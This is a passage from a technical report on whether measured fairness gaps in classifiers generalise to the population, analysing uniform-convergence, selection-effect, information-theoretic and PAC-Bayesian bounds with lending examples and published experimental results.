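A bank with a limit of γ = 0.05 that tries 20 rules will almost certainly find one that appears to comply, even though none does. If it then measured the chosen rule on another 100 people from each group, the gap would average 0.105 again. Selection therefore makes the measured gap too small on average, whereas for a single classifier the bias Lum and colleagues found makes it too large.

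Real cases are usually milder. Two rules that agree about nearly everyone have nearly the same measured gap, so trying both hardly raises the chance of a lucky result. A bank also normally chooses the rule with the fewest errors among those within the limit, rather than the one with the smallest gap. Some of those rules are still within the limit only by luck.

### Uniform convergence within each group

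Uniform convergence gives a margin that holds for every rule in the class at once, including the one chosen on the sample. To bound the gap between groups, the margin must hold within each group separately. Group a's sample acceptance rate is an average over its own n_a records, so the bounds for error rates apply to it with n_a in place of n, and likewise for group b. If every rule's sample acceptance rate is within τ_a of its true rate in group a and within τ_b in group b, then by the triangle inequality every rule's measured gap is within τ_a + τ_b of its true gap.

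For a finite class, the bank can also apply McDiarmid's inequality to the gap and add up the failure probabilities across the rules. With 100 people per group, the margin is 0.19 for one rule and 0.26 for all 20. The selected rule's true gap is 0.10, which is well within 0.26 of its measured gap. For an infinite class, the bound uses the VC dimension instead of the number of rules. The VC dimension within one group is no larger than in the whole population, because any set of people the class shatters in the group is also in the population.

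The guarantee extends to randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier's signed gap is a weighted average of the signed gaps of the rules it mixes, so if every rule is within the margin, the mixture is too.

Researchers have used the same idea for other measures of unfairness. *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences* (2015) limits the class to rules whose predictions in the sample depend little on group. It bounds the dependence in the population by the dependence in the sample plus two terms. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour prove uniform convergence for multicalibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from outcome rates across many groups. Their result holds whatever the classifier's accuracy, so a regulator can set the trade-off between accuracy and fairness separately.

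### Loosening the bound keeps the best rule eligible

Donini and colleagues use uniform convergence to compare two rules. One is h*, the rule with the lowest true error among those whose true unfairness is at most γ. The other is ĥ, the rule that the bank gets by solving the sample problem. Unfairness here is the gap in true positive rates, τ is the uniform margin for the overall error, and τ_a and τ_b are the uniform margins for the two groups' true positive rates. If the bank sets the sample bound at γ + τ_a + τ_b, then with probability at least 1−6δ,

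- R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2τ, and
- U(ĥ) ≤ γ + 2(τ_a + τ_b).

The proof, in outline, assumes a sample on which all three margins hold:

1. *The best rule qualifies.* The true gap of h* is at most γ, so its sample gap is at most γ + τ_a + τ_b, which is the loosened bound.
2. *The chosen rule does at least as well on the sample.* Since h* was available and the bank minimised the sample error, R_S(ĥ) ≤ R_S(h*).
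3. *The errors carry over to the population.* R(ĥ) ≤ R_S(ĥ) + τ ≤ R_S(h*) + τ ≤ R(h*) + 2τ.
4. *So does the gap.* The sample gap of ĥ is at most γ + τ_a + τ_b, and its true gap can be larger by another τ_a + τ_b.

If each margin fails with probability at most δ, this argument bounds the total failure probability by 3δ, so the 6δ in the theorem is larger than necessary.

Suppose the bank has a sample of 30,000 applicants, including 10,000 creditworthy people in each group, and chooses from a class of 1,000 rules. For 95% confidence overall, τ_a and τ_b are each about 0.025, and τ is 0.014. With γ = 0.10, the bank would accept sample gaps of up to 0.15. By the theorem, the chosen rule's error is then within 2.9 percentage points of the best possible, but its true gap could be as large as 0.20, twice the intended limit.

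Loosening the sample bound allows a comparison with h*, which bad luck in the sample could otherwise exclude. But every extra rule this admits has a measured gap above the limit. To certify a true gap of at most 0.10, the bank must instead tighten the sample bound to 0.05, which weakens the accuracy guarantee. A rule with a true gap of 0.05 could have a sample gap of up to 0.10 and be excluded, so the bank can be sure only of nearly matching the accuracy of the best rule with no true gap.

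The theorem loosens the bound more than it needs to. Step 1 concerns only h*, which depends on the population and not on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies to h* directly because it is a fixed rule, even though the bank doesn't know which one. In the example, a sample bound of 0.133 would be enough to keep h* eligible, and the guarantee on the true gap would improve from 0.20 to 0.183.

In their main experiments, Donini and colleagues set the sample bound to zero instead of loosening it. This strengthens the fairness half of the theorem, because a zero sample gap means a true gap of at most τ_a + τ_b. Both gaps are in average scores, since the experiments used the linear substitute. The accuracy half no longer applies, because the best fair rule will hardly ever have a sample gap of exactly zero. *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, by Oneto, Donini and Pontil, extends the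 framework and its guarantees to numerical predictions and to continuous sensitive attributes, such as age.

Agarwal and colleagues loosen their bounds in the same way and prove a similar guarantee for exponentiated gradient. For a class of finite VC dimension, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the mixture's error exceeds that of the best mixture that meets the bounds by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. The mixture violates each bound by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the smallest group in the constraint. These rates require a ceiling on the multipliers that grows as √n and a tolerance ν that shrinks as 1/√n. The theoretical limit on the number of rounds then grows as n².

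### A theorem for every classifier, with a proof for one

Jin and colleagues state their first theorem for all classifiers at once but prove it only for one fixed in advance, and its margin is the same whether the class contains one classifier or infinitely many. The proof shows that, for each classifier, at most a fraction δ of samples are misleading. Different classifiers can have different misleading samples, so a much larger fraction may be misleading about at least one classifier. If each of 201 classifiers had 5% misleading samples, independently of the others, 99.997% of samples would be misleading about at least one of them.

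The theorem as worded is false for a rich enough class. Suppose that features determine who repays, that half of applicants would repay, and that no two applicants have identical features. For any sample, the class of all possible rules then includes one that is right about everyone in the sample and wrong about everyone else. With a = 5, c = 8 and α = 0, this rule's index is 0 on the sample and 0.25 in the population, but the theorem's limit on the difference is 0.041 for 30,000 records.

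For a finite class, a union bound repairs the proof. It replaces ln(4/δ) in the margin with ln(4|H|/δ). Jin and colleagues used 201 cut-offs in their experiments, so at δ = 0.05 the margin becomes about 1.5 times as wide, and 0.041 becomes 0.061. An infinite class needs a condition such as finite VC dimension, which the abstract of the paper's fourth version includes. Their second theorem already has a term for it. Its margin is a constant times

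√[(8d ln(2en/d) + 8 ln(8/δ)) / n],

where d is the VC dimension and e is 2.718. The square root is a standard uniform margin for the error rate, and the constant, which depends on the measured error, converts it into a margin for the index.

For cut-offs on a score that the bank fixed in advance, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives an even better repair. A cut-off's acceptance rate is the share of people who score above it, so the acceptance rates at all cut-offs describe the distribution of scores. With a constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, the inequality covers the whole distribution with the same margin as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single cut-off. It also works for the fractions of false positives and false negatives. With 30,000 records, both are within 0.0085 of their true values for every cut-off at once. The constants in Jin and colleagues' first theorem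 are generous enough that this makes the theorem true as stated for such cut-offs, at least with a = 5, c = 8 and α = 0, 1 or 2.

However, a union bound over 201 rules is valid only if the rules don't depend on the sample, and their 201 classifiers do. They trained the logistic regression on the same records that they used to compare the cut-offs, so another sample would have produced a different score and different classifiers. To cover a trained score, the class has to include every cut-off on every weighted sum of the features that training could have produced. With 100 features, its VC dimension is 101. For an error rate of 15%, the second theorem's margins are then 0.89, 3.5 and 3.2 for α = 0, 1 and 2, all several times the largest value that the index can take.

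The measured index may still be accurate, but with these margins the theorem cannot guarantee that it is. The bank could also avoid the problem by training the score on half the records and choosing the cut-off on the other half. Because the score would not depend on the second half, both error fractions measured there would be within 0.012 of their true values for every cut-off.

### Choosing on one half of the data and correcting on the other

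Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, build a learning procedure around such a split. Their index for equalised odds is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates. They explain why a learner shouldn't demand a gap of exactly zero on the sample. If one group has two creditworthy people and the other has three, the true positive rates are multiples of a half and of a third, so they can match only at 0 or 1. The index uses rates within each group so that small groups count. If it used shares of all applicants, a group that made up 1% of them could never breach a limit of 0.10, however badly the bank treated it.

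They first ask how much data it takes to detect discrimination by a given classifier. Their test flags the classifier if its sample gap exceeds γ/2. With probability at least 1−δ, the test clears a classifier with no true gap and flags one with a true gap of γ or more, provided that

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (γ² P_min),

where P_min is the share of people in the rarest combination of group and label. In the lending example, this is the 15% of applicants who belong to group a and would default. For γ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the test needs about 69,000 applicants. A classifier with a true gap between 0 and 0.10 may get either result.

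The learning procedure has two stages:

1. On the first half of the data, the bank finds the rule with the fewest errors among those whose sample gap is below a small tolerance.
2. On the second half, it corrects that rule. It chooses four probabilities of acceptance, one for each combination of group and initial decision, to minimise error while keeping the gap on this half below a second tolerance.

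The first tolerance includes only the margin for one fixed rule, as in the smaller loosening above. Woodworth and colleagues compare the result with the best of the rules in the class that have no true gap. With high probability, the extra error is at most a constant times √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (nP_min)], and the true gap at most a constant times √[ln(1/δ) / (nP_min)]. The bound on the gap does not include the VC dimension d, so the amount of data needed to control the gap doesn't depend on how rich the class is. That amount is of the same order as the amount needed to detect a gap of that size with their test, and they describe the procedure as statistically optimal up to constant factors.

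The VC dimension no longer matters because the second stage sets only a few acceptance rates. Let t be the first rule's true positive rate in one group. If the bank accepts a share p₁ of the people the rule accepted and a share p₀ of those it refused, the corrected rate is p₁t + p₀(1−t). An error of 0.02 in measuring t changes this by at most 0.02, whatever p₁ and p₀ are. So once the bank has measured the first rule's four rates, it knows the rates of every possible correction to the same accuracy.

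Woodworth and colleagues also prove that removing a gap of γ completely need not raise the error by more than γ. They do this by giving both groups the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates. In the lending example, Rule 2 has false positive rates of 20% in group a and 10% in group b, and true positive rates of 85.7% and 86.7%. To bring group b to 20% and 85.7%, the bank would refuse 3% of the people in group b that Rule 2 accepts and accept 11% of those it refuses. The overall error would rise from 14% to 16.3%, well below the limit of 24%. Another correction might make fewer mistakes, but this one equalises the rates by making worse decisions about group b, including lending to twice as many people in that group who would default.

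The fairness guarantee doesn't depend on how the bank carried out the first stage, because the second stage treats the rule as fixed. The correction therefore works equally well on a neural network or a rule from an approximate search. Only the accuracy guarantee requires an exact solution to the first stage. The bank can also repeat the correction as new repayment records arrive, without retraining the rule.

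### How much worse is the first stage alone?

If the bank stops after the first stage, the bound on the true gap includes the VC dimension again. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this partly reflects a real selection effect. For some class and some population, the first-stage rule has, with probability at least one half, a true gap of at least

3 ln((|H|−1)/5) / (4nP_min).

Choosing a classifier on the same sample can hide more unfairness when the class contains more rules, but the effect is modest. With a million rules and about 1,000 people in the rarest combination of group and label, the formula gives 0.009, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of a rate based on 1,000 people.

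The result only partly supports Woodworth and colleagues' view that their upper bound depends on the right quantities. The lower bound shrinks as 1/n and the upper bound as 1/√n, so the ratio of the upper to the lower grows with the sample size. The lower bound exceeds the two-stage procedure's margin only when the logarithm of the number of rules is large compared with √(nP_min). For classes of moderate size and large samples, the theorem does not show whether the second stage improves on the first.

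### Correction alone can ruin a good classifier

Woodworth and colleagues construct a population where a bank does badly if it trains an ordinary classifier without the fairness constraint and relies on the correction afterwards. Half of all applicants would repay. Membership of one group matches the label for 95% of people, and one other yes-or-no feature matches it for 90%; the two are independent given the label. The most accurate rule accepts everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other, with an error of 5%. Its decisions depend only on group membership, so a correction that achieves equalised odds can do no better than a coin toss. A rule based on the other feature satisfies equalised odds without correction, with an error of 10%.

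This case is extreme, since few lenders face groups that almost determine repayment. It also depends on the bank keeping only the yes-or-no decisions. The estimated probabilities of repayment still vary with the other feature within each group, so a correction that uses them can recover the 10% rule. Hardt and colleagues had shown that correcting the best possible probability estimates gives an optimal fair classifier.

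In practice, the bank has to learn those estimates from a restricted class, and Woodworth and colleagues show that the failure can then recur. Suppose the bank's model may use only one feature, and the bank selects group membership. After the correction, the model predicts a probability of one half for everybody. Its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model that uses the other feature. Including the constraint in training prevents this, because a rule based on group membership would violate it.

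### The optimal procedure is too slow to run

The first stage has to minimise a count of errors subject to limits on other counts. Woodworth and colleagues prove that even a less demanding problem takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming that no fast algorithm can certify that a random system of parity equations has no near-solution. In their problem, the learner may return any function, including a randomised one, whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of that of the best linear score whose decisions satisfy equalised odds. The function's own equalised-odds gap must be below 1/8.

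The proof turns a known hard problem into a fair-learning problem. The people in the hard problem become one group. The other group contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that the overall loss can be low only if decisions about them are accurate. Equalised odds then requires similarly accurate decisions in the first group, so any fast method for fair learning would also solve the hard problem.

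As a tractable alternative, Woodworth and colleagues propose "equalised correlations". Writing R for the score, A for the group and Y for the label, it requires

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A).

For a linear score, this condition is a single linear constraint. If the bank measures error by squared loss, correcting the best linear score after training works as well as including the constraint in training. For linear scores, the condition is equivalent to equalised odds when features, group and label are jointly normal. A yes-or-no label can't be normally distributed, so for loan decisions the condition is weaker than equalised odds.

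### How many people do the guarantees ask for?

The table below shows how many people the bank needs in each group to be 95% confident that the measured acceptance gap is within 0.05 of the true one. Each group's measured acceptance rate has to be within 0.025 of its true value for every rule covered. The VC rows use the square-root formula from Jin and colleagues' second theorem.

| Rules covered | People in each group |
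|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 3,500 |
| 201 rules, fixed in advance | 7,700 |
| A million rules, fixed in advance | 14,600 |
| Every cut-off on a fixed score, Massart's constant | 3,500 |
| Every cut-off on a fixed score, VC bound (dimension 1) | 255,000 |
| VC bound, dimension 10 | 1.8 million |
| VC bound, dimension 101 | 18 million |

Few lenders have 1.8 million records for each group, and that figure is for a VC dimension of only 10, which is the dimension of a weighted sum of nine features with a free cut-off. But these sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. The two rows for cut-offs on a score cover the same rules and the same people, yet the general formula gives a sample size more than 70 times as large. Another textbook version of the VC bound, based on Rademacher complexity, reduces the 1.8 million to about 450,000.

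A simple population shows how much of the remainder comes from the method of proof. Suppose applicants come in ten types, and the class contains every rule that accepts some types and refuses the others. The class can produce any pattern of decisions on ten people of different types, so its VC dimension is 10. It contains only 1,024 rules, and the union bound requires about 9,050 people in each group, though 3,500 would often be enough. With 3,500 in each group and the ten types equally common in both, the largest error in the measured gap across all 1,024 rules averages 0.029. For one fixed rule that accepts half the types, the average error is about 0.01.

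A bank with 3,500 people per group and a class of VC dimension 10 therefore has reason not to quote the fixed-classifier margin of error for a rule it chose on those same people, but no reason to conclude that its measured gap is meaningless. As the VC figures suggest, the data required in the worst case do grow roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

The VC bound is so demanding partly because it must hold for every population and every rule in the class, including rules that no training method would return. Other bounds, such as the information-theoretic ones in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), depend on how the learning algorithm uses the data.

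## Do neural networks overfit fairness?

VC bounds allow for the worst rule in the class, and a large neural network could learn such a rule because it can fit almost any pattern of labels on its training data. Networks still often have low error rates on new data. Their fairness may not generalise as well, because it depends on how errors are distributed across groups, some of them small.

### When the network fits every label

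Suppose the bank trains a network large enough to classify all 1,000 past applicants correctly. Its equalised-odds gaps and generalised entropy index are then all zero on those applicants.

The network therefore meets any bound γ on either index, so the constraint excludes nothing and has no effect. A penalty has no effect either, because λ times zero is zero for every λ. In exponentiated gradient, the multipliers fall towards zero once there is no violation. If the network then accepts 90% of new creditworthy applicants in group a and 75% in group b, its true gap is 0.15, and the bank could not have learned this from the training figures. The constraint can still have an effect early in training, when the network makes mistakes. A penalty may then steer it towards one perfect fit instead of another, but the bound doesn't determine which.

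Demographic parity behaves differently, because the share of positive labels may differ between groups. In the lending example, a perfect fit has an acceptance gap of 0.10, so a bound of γ = 0.05 rules it out. The bank has to misclassify at least 25 people, for instance by refusing 25 creditworthy applicants in group a. But a network that can memorise 1,000 labels can also memorise them with 25 changed. It can therefore satisfy the constraint, even though the constraint is active, by making 25 exceptions that have little effect on how it classifies anyone else.

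### Evidence from photographs

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, tested this on CelebA by predicting whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, with men and women as the groups. They first trained ResNet-10 models, which are small image-recognition networks. The difference between test and training values was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error.

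They then trained the larger ResNet-18 with the grid-search version of Agarwal and colleagues' method. Their measure of violation adds the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates. Balanced error is the average of the error rates for the two labels. The balanced error figures below are calculated from the published totals.

| Tolerance | Balanced error, training → test | Violation, training → test |
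|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.6% → 7.7% | 6.7% → 20.3% |
| 0.05 | 8.2% → 8.2% | 9.5% → 17.9% |
| 0.10 | 6.4% → 7.3% | 11.4% → 26.2% |

The error hardly changes between training and test, but the fairness violation roughly doubles or triples. These networks had not fitted every label, so fairness can fail to generalise well before the constraint becomes completely inactive.

The likely reason is that CelebA has few blond men. Its standard training set has about 1,400 among 163,000 photographs, and its test set has 180, compared with about 2,500 blond women. If a network's accuracy on blond men drops by 20 percentage points, the violation can rise by 20 points, but the balanced error rises by only 0.7 points. The true positive rate measured on the 180 men in the test set has a margin of error of about 6 points, so sampling error in the test set alone is unlikely to explain increases of 8 to 15 points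 at all three tolerances.

Simple models showed almost no such effect. For logistic regression with exponentiated gradient, the test violation exceeded the training violation by at most 0.3 points on Adult and 0.7 points on the Dutch census. The datasets differ as well as the models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a large network from that of a very small group.

### Larger margins for smaller groups

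Deng and colleagues propose to make the network keep its distance from the rarer cases. The margin of a training example is the score for its correct label minus the highest score for any other label. Let mᵢ be the smallest margin among the nᵢ training examples with label i, of which nᵢₐ are in group a and nᵢ_b in group b. For a network that fits every label, they bound the balanced error plus α times the violation by a quantity proportional to

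Σᵢ (1/mᵢ) × [1/√nᵢ + α(1/√nᵢₐ + 1/√nᵢ_b)].

Moving the decision boundary away from one label brings it closer to the other, so the two margins have a fixed sum. The bound is smallest when each margin is proportional to the square root of its bracket. Suppose each label has 1,000 examples. One label's examples are split 500/500 between the groups, and the other's are split 900/100. The two margins should be equal when α = 0, but when α = 1 the label with the 900/100 split should get a margin 17% larger than the other's.

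During training, the method subtracts the required margin, plus a further allowance for the smaller group, from the correct label's score before computing the loss. Examples that the network classifies correctly by a narrow margin therefore still add to the loss, which can keep pushing the boundary away from the smaller group after training errors reach zero. Once trained, the network doesn't require group membership as an input.

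| Tolerance | Test violation, ordinary loss | Margins by label only | Margins by label and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.3% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 17.9% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 26.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The middle method, LDAM, is older and does not use the groups. It accounts for most of the improvement. Group margins add at most 2.6 points more, which for blond men is about five photographs.

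These results probably overstate the method's performance. Deng and colleagues chose each approach's settings by their loss on the test set, and their own approach had more settings to adjust. At two of the three tolerances, their method's test violation is lower than its training violation, which selecting on the test set would tend to produce. They repeated the training 20 times with the chosen settings and still found a clear advantage over the ordinary loss, but those runs used the same test photographs.

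It is also unclear how much the theory contributed. The search covered values of α only up to 0.01, at which the groups hardly affect the formula, and margins of at most 0.02. Differences between a network's scores are often several units, so unless the software rescales the scores, margins that small should have very little effect.

### Overfitting as the sample grows

*FIFA* used one fixed training set, whereas Firas Laakom and colleagues varied the amount of data in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. For each sample size n, they drew 2n records 21 times and randomly split each draw into equal training and test halves 50 times, training 1,050 networks for every point on their charts. They compared ordinary ERM with five methods that add a fairness penalty to the loss. Three of the penalties target demographic parity, one equalised odds and one equal opportunity.

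On COMPAS, with men and women as the groups, ERM and all three demographic parity methods were less fair on the test half than on the training half, especially with little data. Some of the penalties made this difference slightly smaller than it was with ERM, while others made it larger, in some cases twice as large.

A larger fairness generalisation gap doesn't necessarily mean a less fair classifier. Suppose ERM has an acceptance gap of 0.15 on training data and 0.16 on test data, while a penalised network has gaps of 0.00 and 0.05. The penalised network overfits five times as much but is still much fairer. A penalty can widen the difference between the training and test gaps because it acts directly on the training gap and only indirectly on the test gap.

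Laakom and colleagues plot each method's overfitting but tabulate only its unfairness on the test set. In the table below, the first method penalises the acceptance gap, and the other two penalise the statistical dependence between predictions and group. The last row is a benchmark calculated for this comparison. It shows the average gap that chance alone would produce on a test set of n people, four-fifths of them men, if a rule accepted exactly half of each group in the population.

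| Test acceptance gap, COMPAS by gender | n = 250 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty (DiffDP) | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Dependence penalty (HSIC) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| Dependence penalty (Prejudice Remover) | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Chance alone | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.020 |

More data helped only the gap penalty, whose test unfairness roughly halved as the sample grew tenfold. A quantity proportional to 1/√n would have fallen by a factor of 3.2. The two dependence penalties left a steady gap of 0.10 to 0.14, which is too large and too stable to come mainly from overfitting. They probably never removed the gap even on the training sample. On Adult, test unfairness barely changed for any of the three penalties between 7,500 and 20,000 records, so a shortage of data did not cause the unfairness that remained.

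The gap penalty's figures are close to those in the chance row. Laakom and colleagues define population unfairness as the average gap measured on fresh samples of size n, so it includes the upward bias of small samples. Even if a penalty drove the training gap to zero and the network were perfectly fair in the population, their measure could still show overfitting of up to about 0.06 at n = 250. The chance row is an upper limit if the gap is between average scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, because scores vary less. Even so, a good part of the gap penalty's apparent unfairness may be noise in the test set.

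### Balanced batches

A network learns from small batches of records, and Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of each batch from each group. On COMPAS with 2,500 records, this cut test unfairness from 0.026 to 0.003 with the gap penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 with HSIC, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 with Prejudice Remover. On Adult by gender, it cut unfairness by about a half to four-fifths. The caption's claim that balancing reduces unfairness "by an order of magnitude" is true of only a few of these comparisons.

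They present the technique as an application of their theory, in which the bound is smallest when the groups are of equal size. But that bound depends on the number of different people in the training sample, and drawing the same women more often doesn't increase that number. A simpler explanation is that a batch with few women gives a very noisy estimate of the gap, so balancing the batches makes the penalty less noisy.

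The figure of 0.003 is also somewhat suspicious. If the test half contained about 2,000 men and 500 women, chance alone would produce a larger average gap unless the network's outputs had a standard deviation below about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In that case, the network would be fair mainly because its outputs were nearly the same for everyone.

### Bounds based on what the network learned from its sample

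Whether a network's training figures can mislead depends on how closely it has adapted to its sample. Mutual information, I, measures this as the amount of information the trained classifier contains about the training data, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A classifier that does not depend on the training data has I = 0, and one that the bank picks from K fixed candidates has I of at most ln K.

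For demographic parity, Laakom and colleagues derive a bound on the average fairness generalisation gap. In its simplest version, and leaving out small constants, it is

√[ (n/2) × (1/n_a + 1/n_b)² × I ].

When the groups are the same size, the bound is √(8I/n). For a choice among 201 cut-offs with n = 2,500 records, I is at most 5.3 and the bound is 0.13. If one group makes up a fifth of the sample, the bound rises to 0.20. The formula doesn't include the labels because an acceptance gap doesn't use them. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the number of records in the smallest combination of group and label.

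The formula exaggerates the effect of imbalance. If the smaller group shrinks from half the sample to 1%, the bound grows 25-fold, while the McDiarmid margin for a fixed classifier grows only 5-fold. The proof assumes that changing any record could move the gap as much as changing one from the small group, but 99% of the records are in the large group, where changing one moves the gap far less.

For a real network, I is hard to estimate and can be infinite, because the weights are continuous numbers that could encode the whole sample. Laakom and colleagues therefore use a second construction:

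1. They arrange 2n records in n pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which record goes into the training half.
2. They train the network and measure its unfairness on both halves.
3. They estimate how much the difference between the two measurements reveals about the first coin, given the 2n records.

One coin flip carries at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information, so this quantity is always finite. In the paper's charts, the resulting bound closely follows the observed overfitting.

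As stated, this version can't be correct. If the calculation uses the whole sample at once, which the paper describes as the easy case to estimate, and the groups are equal, the bound is never more than √(22/n). For 2,500 records that is 0.094, whatever the learning algorithm does. But a rule could refuse everyone in the training half and, outside it, accept everyone in group a and nobody in group b. Its acceptance gap would be 0 in training and essentially 1 on the test half, far above the bound. The error in the proof is that it treats all n coins as independent of the classifier but counts the information about only one. A valid argument from the same starting point gives √(2I), which doesn't depend on the group sizes. The close fit in the charts is therefore an observation about those networks and doesn't guarantee anything about others.

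The method also has the practical drawback of needing many retrained networks and a test set as large as the training set. A bank with that many spare records could use them to measure the gap directly.

### Limited dependence and enough people

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, give a simpler result for the acceptance gap. Let κ be an upper limit on the information that the classifier reveals about the features and groups in its training sample, and let p_a and p_b be the groups' shares of the population. The average difference between the true gap and the sample gap is then at most

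(1/p_a + 1/p_b) × √[(κ + ln 2) / 2n].

The bound is small only if κ is small compared with n and neither group is too rare. Some fairness methods limit only what the classifier reveals about group membership, which is not enough. A network could reveal nothing about who belonged to which group and still have memorised everyone's other features, in which case its sample gap would be a poor guide to its gap among new people.

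For a choice among 201 fixed cut-offs, κ is at most 5.3. These are the sample sizes that would bring the bound down to 0.05:

| Share of the smaller group | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19,000 |
| 10% | 148,000 |
| 1% | 12.2 million |

If the groups are the same size, this is close to the total of 15,400 people that the union bound requires for the same 201 rules, although the union bound holds with 95% confidence and this one applies to an average.

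The requirement for rare groups is too strict. When the smaller group falls from 10% to 1%, the number of records required grows 83-fold under this bound, but only about 9-fold for a fixed classifier under McDiarmid's inequality. Zamani and colleagues correctly write that the dependence on group size is not an artefact of information theory, but its steepness is an artefact of Hoeffding's lemma. The proof gives each member of a group with share p a weight of 1/p. Hoeffding's lemma uses only the largest possible value, whose square is 1/p², while the variance is at most 1/p.

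The result also covers repeated use of the same data. If the bank adjusts its model in several rounds and each round reveals a limited amount of new information about the sample, the amounts add up. A hundred rounds of at most half a nat each give κ = 50, and with equal groups the bank would need about 162,000 records. The total includes information from rounds that produced no final model, such as checking the fairness figures before deciding whether to continue.

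A usable κ is hard to find for a neural network. The only limit that always holds is the storage size of the weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which at 16 bits each could hold about 120 million nats. The formula would then require about 400 billion records. An ordinary trained network surely reveals far less about its sample than that, but the bank would have to prove it, for example by adding enough random noise during training.

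### PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian theory measures dependence on the data in a way the bank can calculate. Before it sees the sample, the bank fixes a probability distribution π over the classifiers, called the prior. After training it has another distribution ρ, the posterior, and it makes each decision with a classifier drawn from ρ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), which is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over classifiers drawn from ρ. With a uniform prior over 201 cut-offs, the divergence is ln 201 = 5.3 if the posterior puts all its weight on a single cut-off, and about 0.7 if it spreads its weight evenly over half of them. The bound grows with this divergence but doesn't depend directly on the size of the class, so a very rich class can have a small bound if training moves the distribution only a little.

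Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, extend an earlier bound by Luca Oneto and colleagues to demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. For demographic parity, with probability at least 1−δ, the true gap of the randomised classifier exceeds its sample gap by at most

√[(KL + ln(4√n_a/δ)) / 2n_a] + √[(KL + ln(4√n_b/δ)) / 2n_b].

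With 10,000 people in each group, KL = 10 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.062. The bound holds for every posterior at once, so the bank can choose ρ using the same data.

The new paper replaces it with a version that is tighter when the rates are close to 0 or 100%, but no tighter near 50%. If both groups have a 5% acceptance rate in the sample, the margin in the same example falls to 0.027.

An upper bound is normally enough for an error rate, but bounding the gap between two groups' acceptance rates takes both upper and lower bounds. If a bank knows only that the acceptance rate is at most 60% in group a and at most 50% in group b, the gap could be anything from 0 to 60 percentage points. The bank needs an upper bound for the group with the higher true rate and a lower bound for the other. Since it doesn't know which group has the higher rate, it needs both bounds for both groups. Bastian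 and colleagues therefore divide δ among four bounds.

A randomised classifier draws a rule at random for each applicant, which few lenders want. The usual fixed alternative is a weighted majority vote, which accepts an applicant if the classifiers that would accept have more than half of the total weight. The vote's error is at most twice the randomised classifier's error.

No such rule exists for gaps. Suppose one classifier, with weight 51%, accepts exactly the members of group a, and another, with weight 49%, accepts exactly the members of group b. The randomised classifier accepts 51% of group a and 49% of group b, a gap of 0.02. The majority vote always matches the first classifier, so its gap is 1.

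Bastian and colleagues get round this by treating each group's acceptance rate separately. Let g be the randomised classifier's acceptance rate in a group and v the majority vote's. Among the applicants whom the vote accepts, let u₁ be the average weight of the classifiers that would accept. Let u₀ be the same average among those it refuses. Then g = u₁v + u₀(1−v), and so

v = (g − u₀) / (u₁ − u₀).

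The bank can bound g with the theorem above. To bound u₁ and u₀, Bastian and colleagues find the most even split of the classifiers' weights into two groups. If that split is 60 to 40, the winning side always has at least 60% of the weight, so u₁ is at least 0.6 and u₀ is at most 0.4. With g = 0.55, their formulas then place v between 0.25 and 0.92, which is hardly informative. If the split is 95 to 5, v lies between 0.53 and 0.58.

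In this version, the guarantee is therefore tight only if one classifier has most of the weight. With many classifiers of similar weight, some division is close to even and the limits are useless. Bastian and colleagues also use a version in which the weights vary randomly around the chosen values. In that version, the bank can tighten the guarantee by scaling up all the weights, but this also increases the KL.

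**Training on the bound itself.** Because the bounds hold for every posterior, the bank can minimise them directly. The algorithm picks ρ to minimise

(1−λ) × (upper bound on error) + λ × (upper bound on unfairness),

and the finished classifier comes with its own guarantee. Gradient descent does this for the randomised classifier. To get a majority vote, the algorithm then sets the smallest weights to zero, shifts weight towards the largest, and scales up all the weights, continuing each step for as long as the bound improves.

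### How tight the bounds are in practice

Bastian and colleagues used four datasets, with a fifth of each held back for testing. MEPS, the least familiar of them, is a survey of medical spending, and the task is to predict who has few medical visits. Their classifiers were votes among decision stumps, each of which compares one feature with a cut-off that they had fixed in advance. They tried several values of λ and three types of prior, and reported the combination with the lowest bound on unfairness. (Picking the best of three priors strictly requires a slightly wider margin.)

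The table covers the majority votes trained for demographic parity between men and women. The last column, calculated for this report as a comparison, is the average test gap plus the 95% McDiarmid margin for the size of the test set.

| Dataset | Test error | Error if everyone gets the commoner label | Test gap | PAC-Bayesian bound | Test gap plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.3% | 24% | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
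| COMPAS | 36.3% | 47% | 0.149 | 0.242 | 0.254 |
| German credit | 29.4% | 30% | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.237 |
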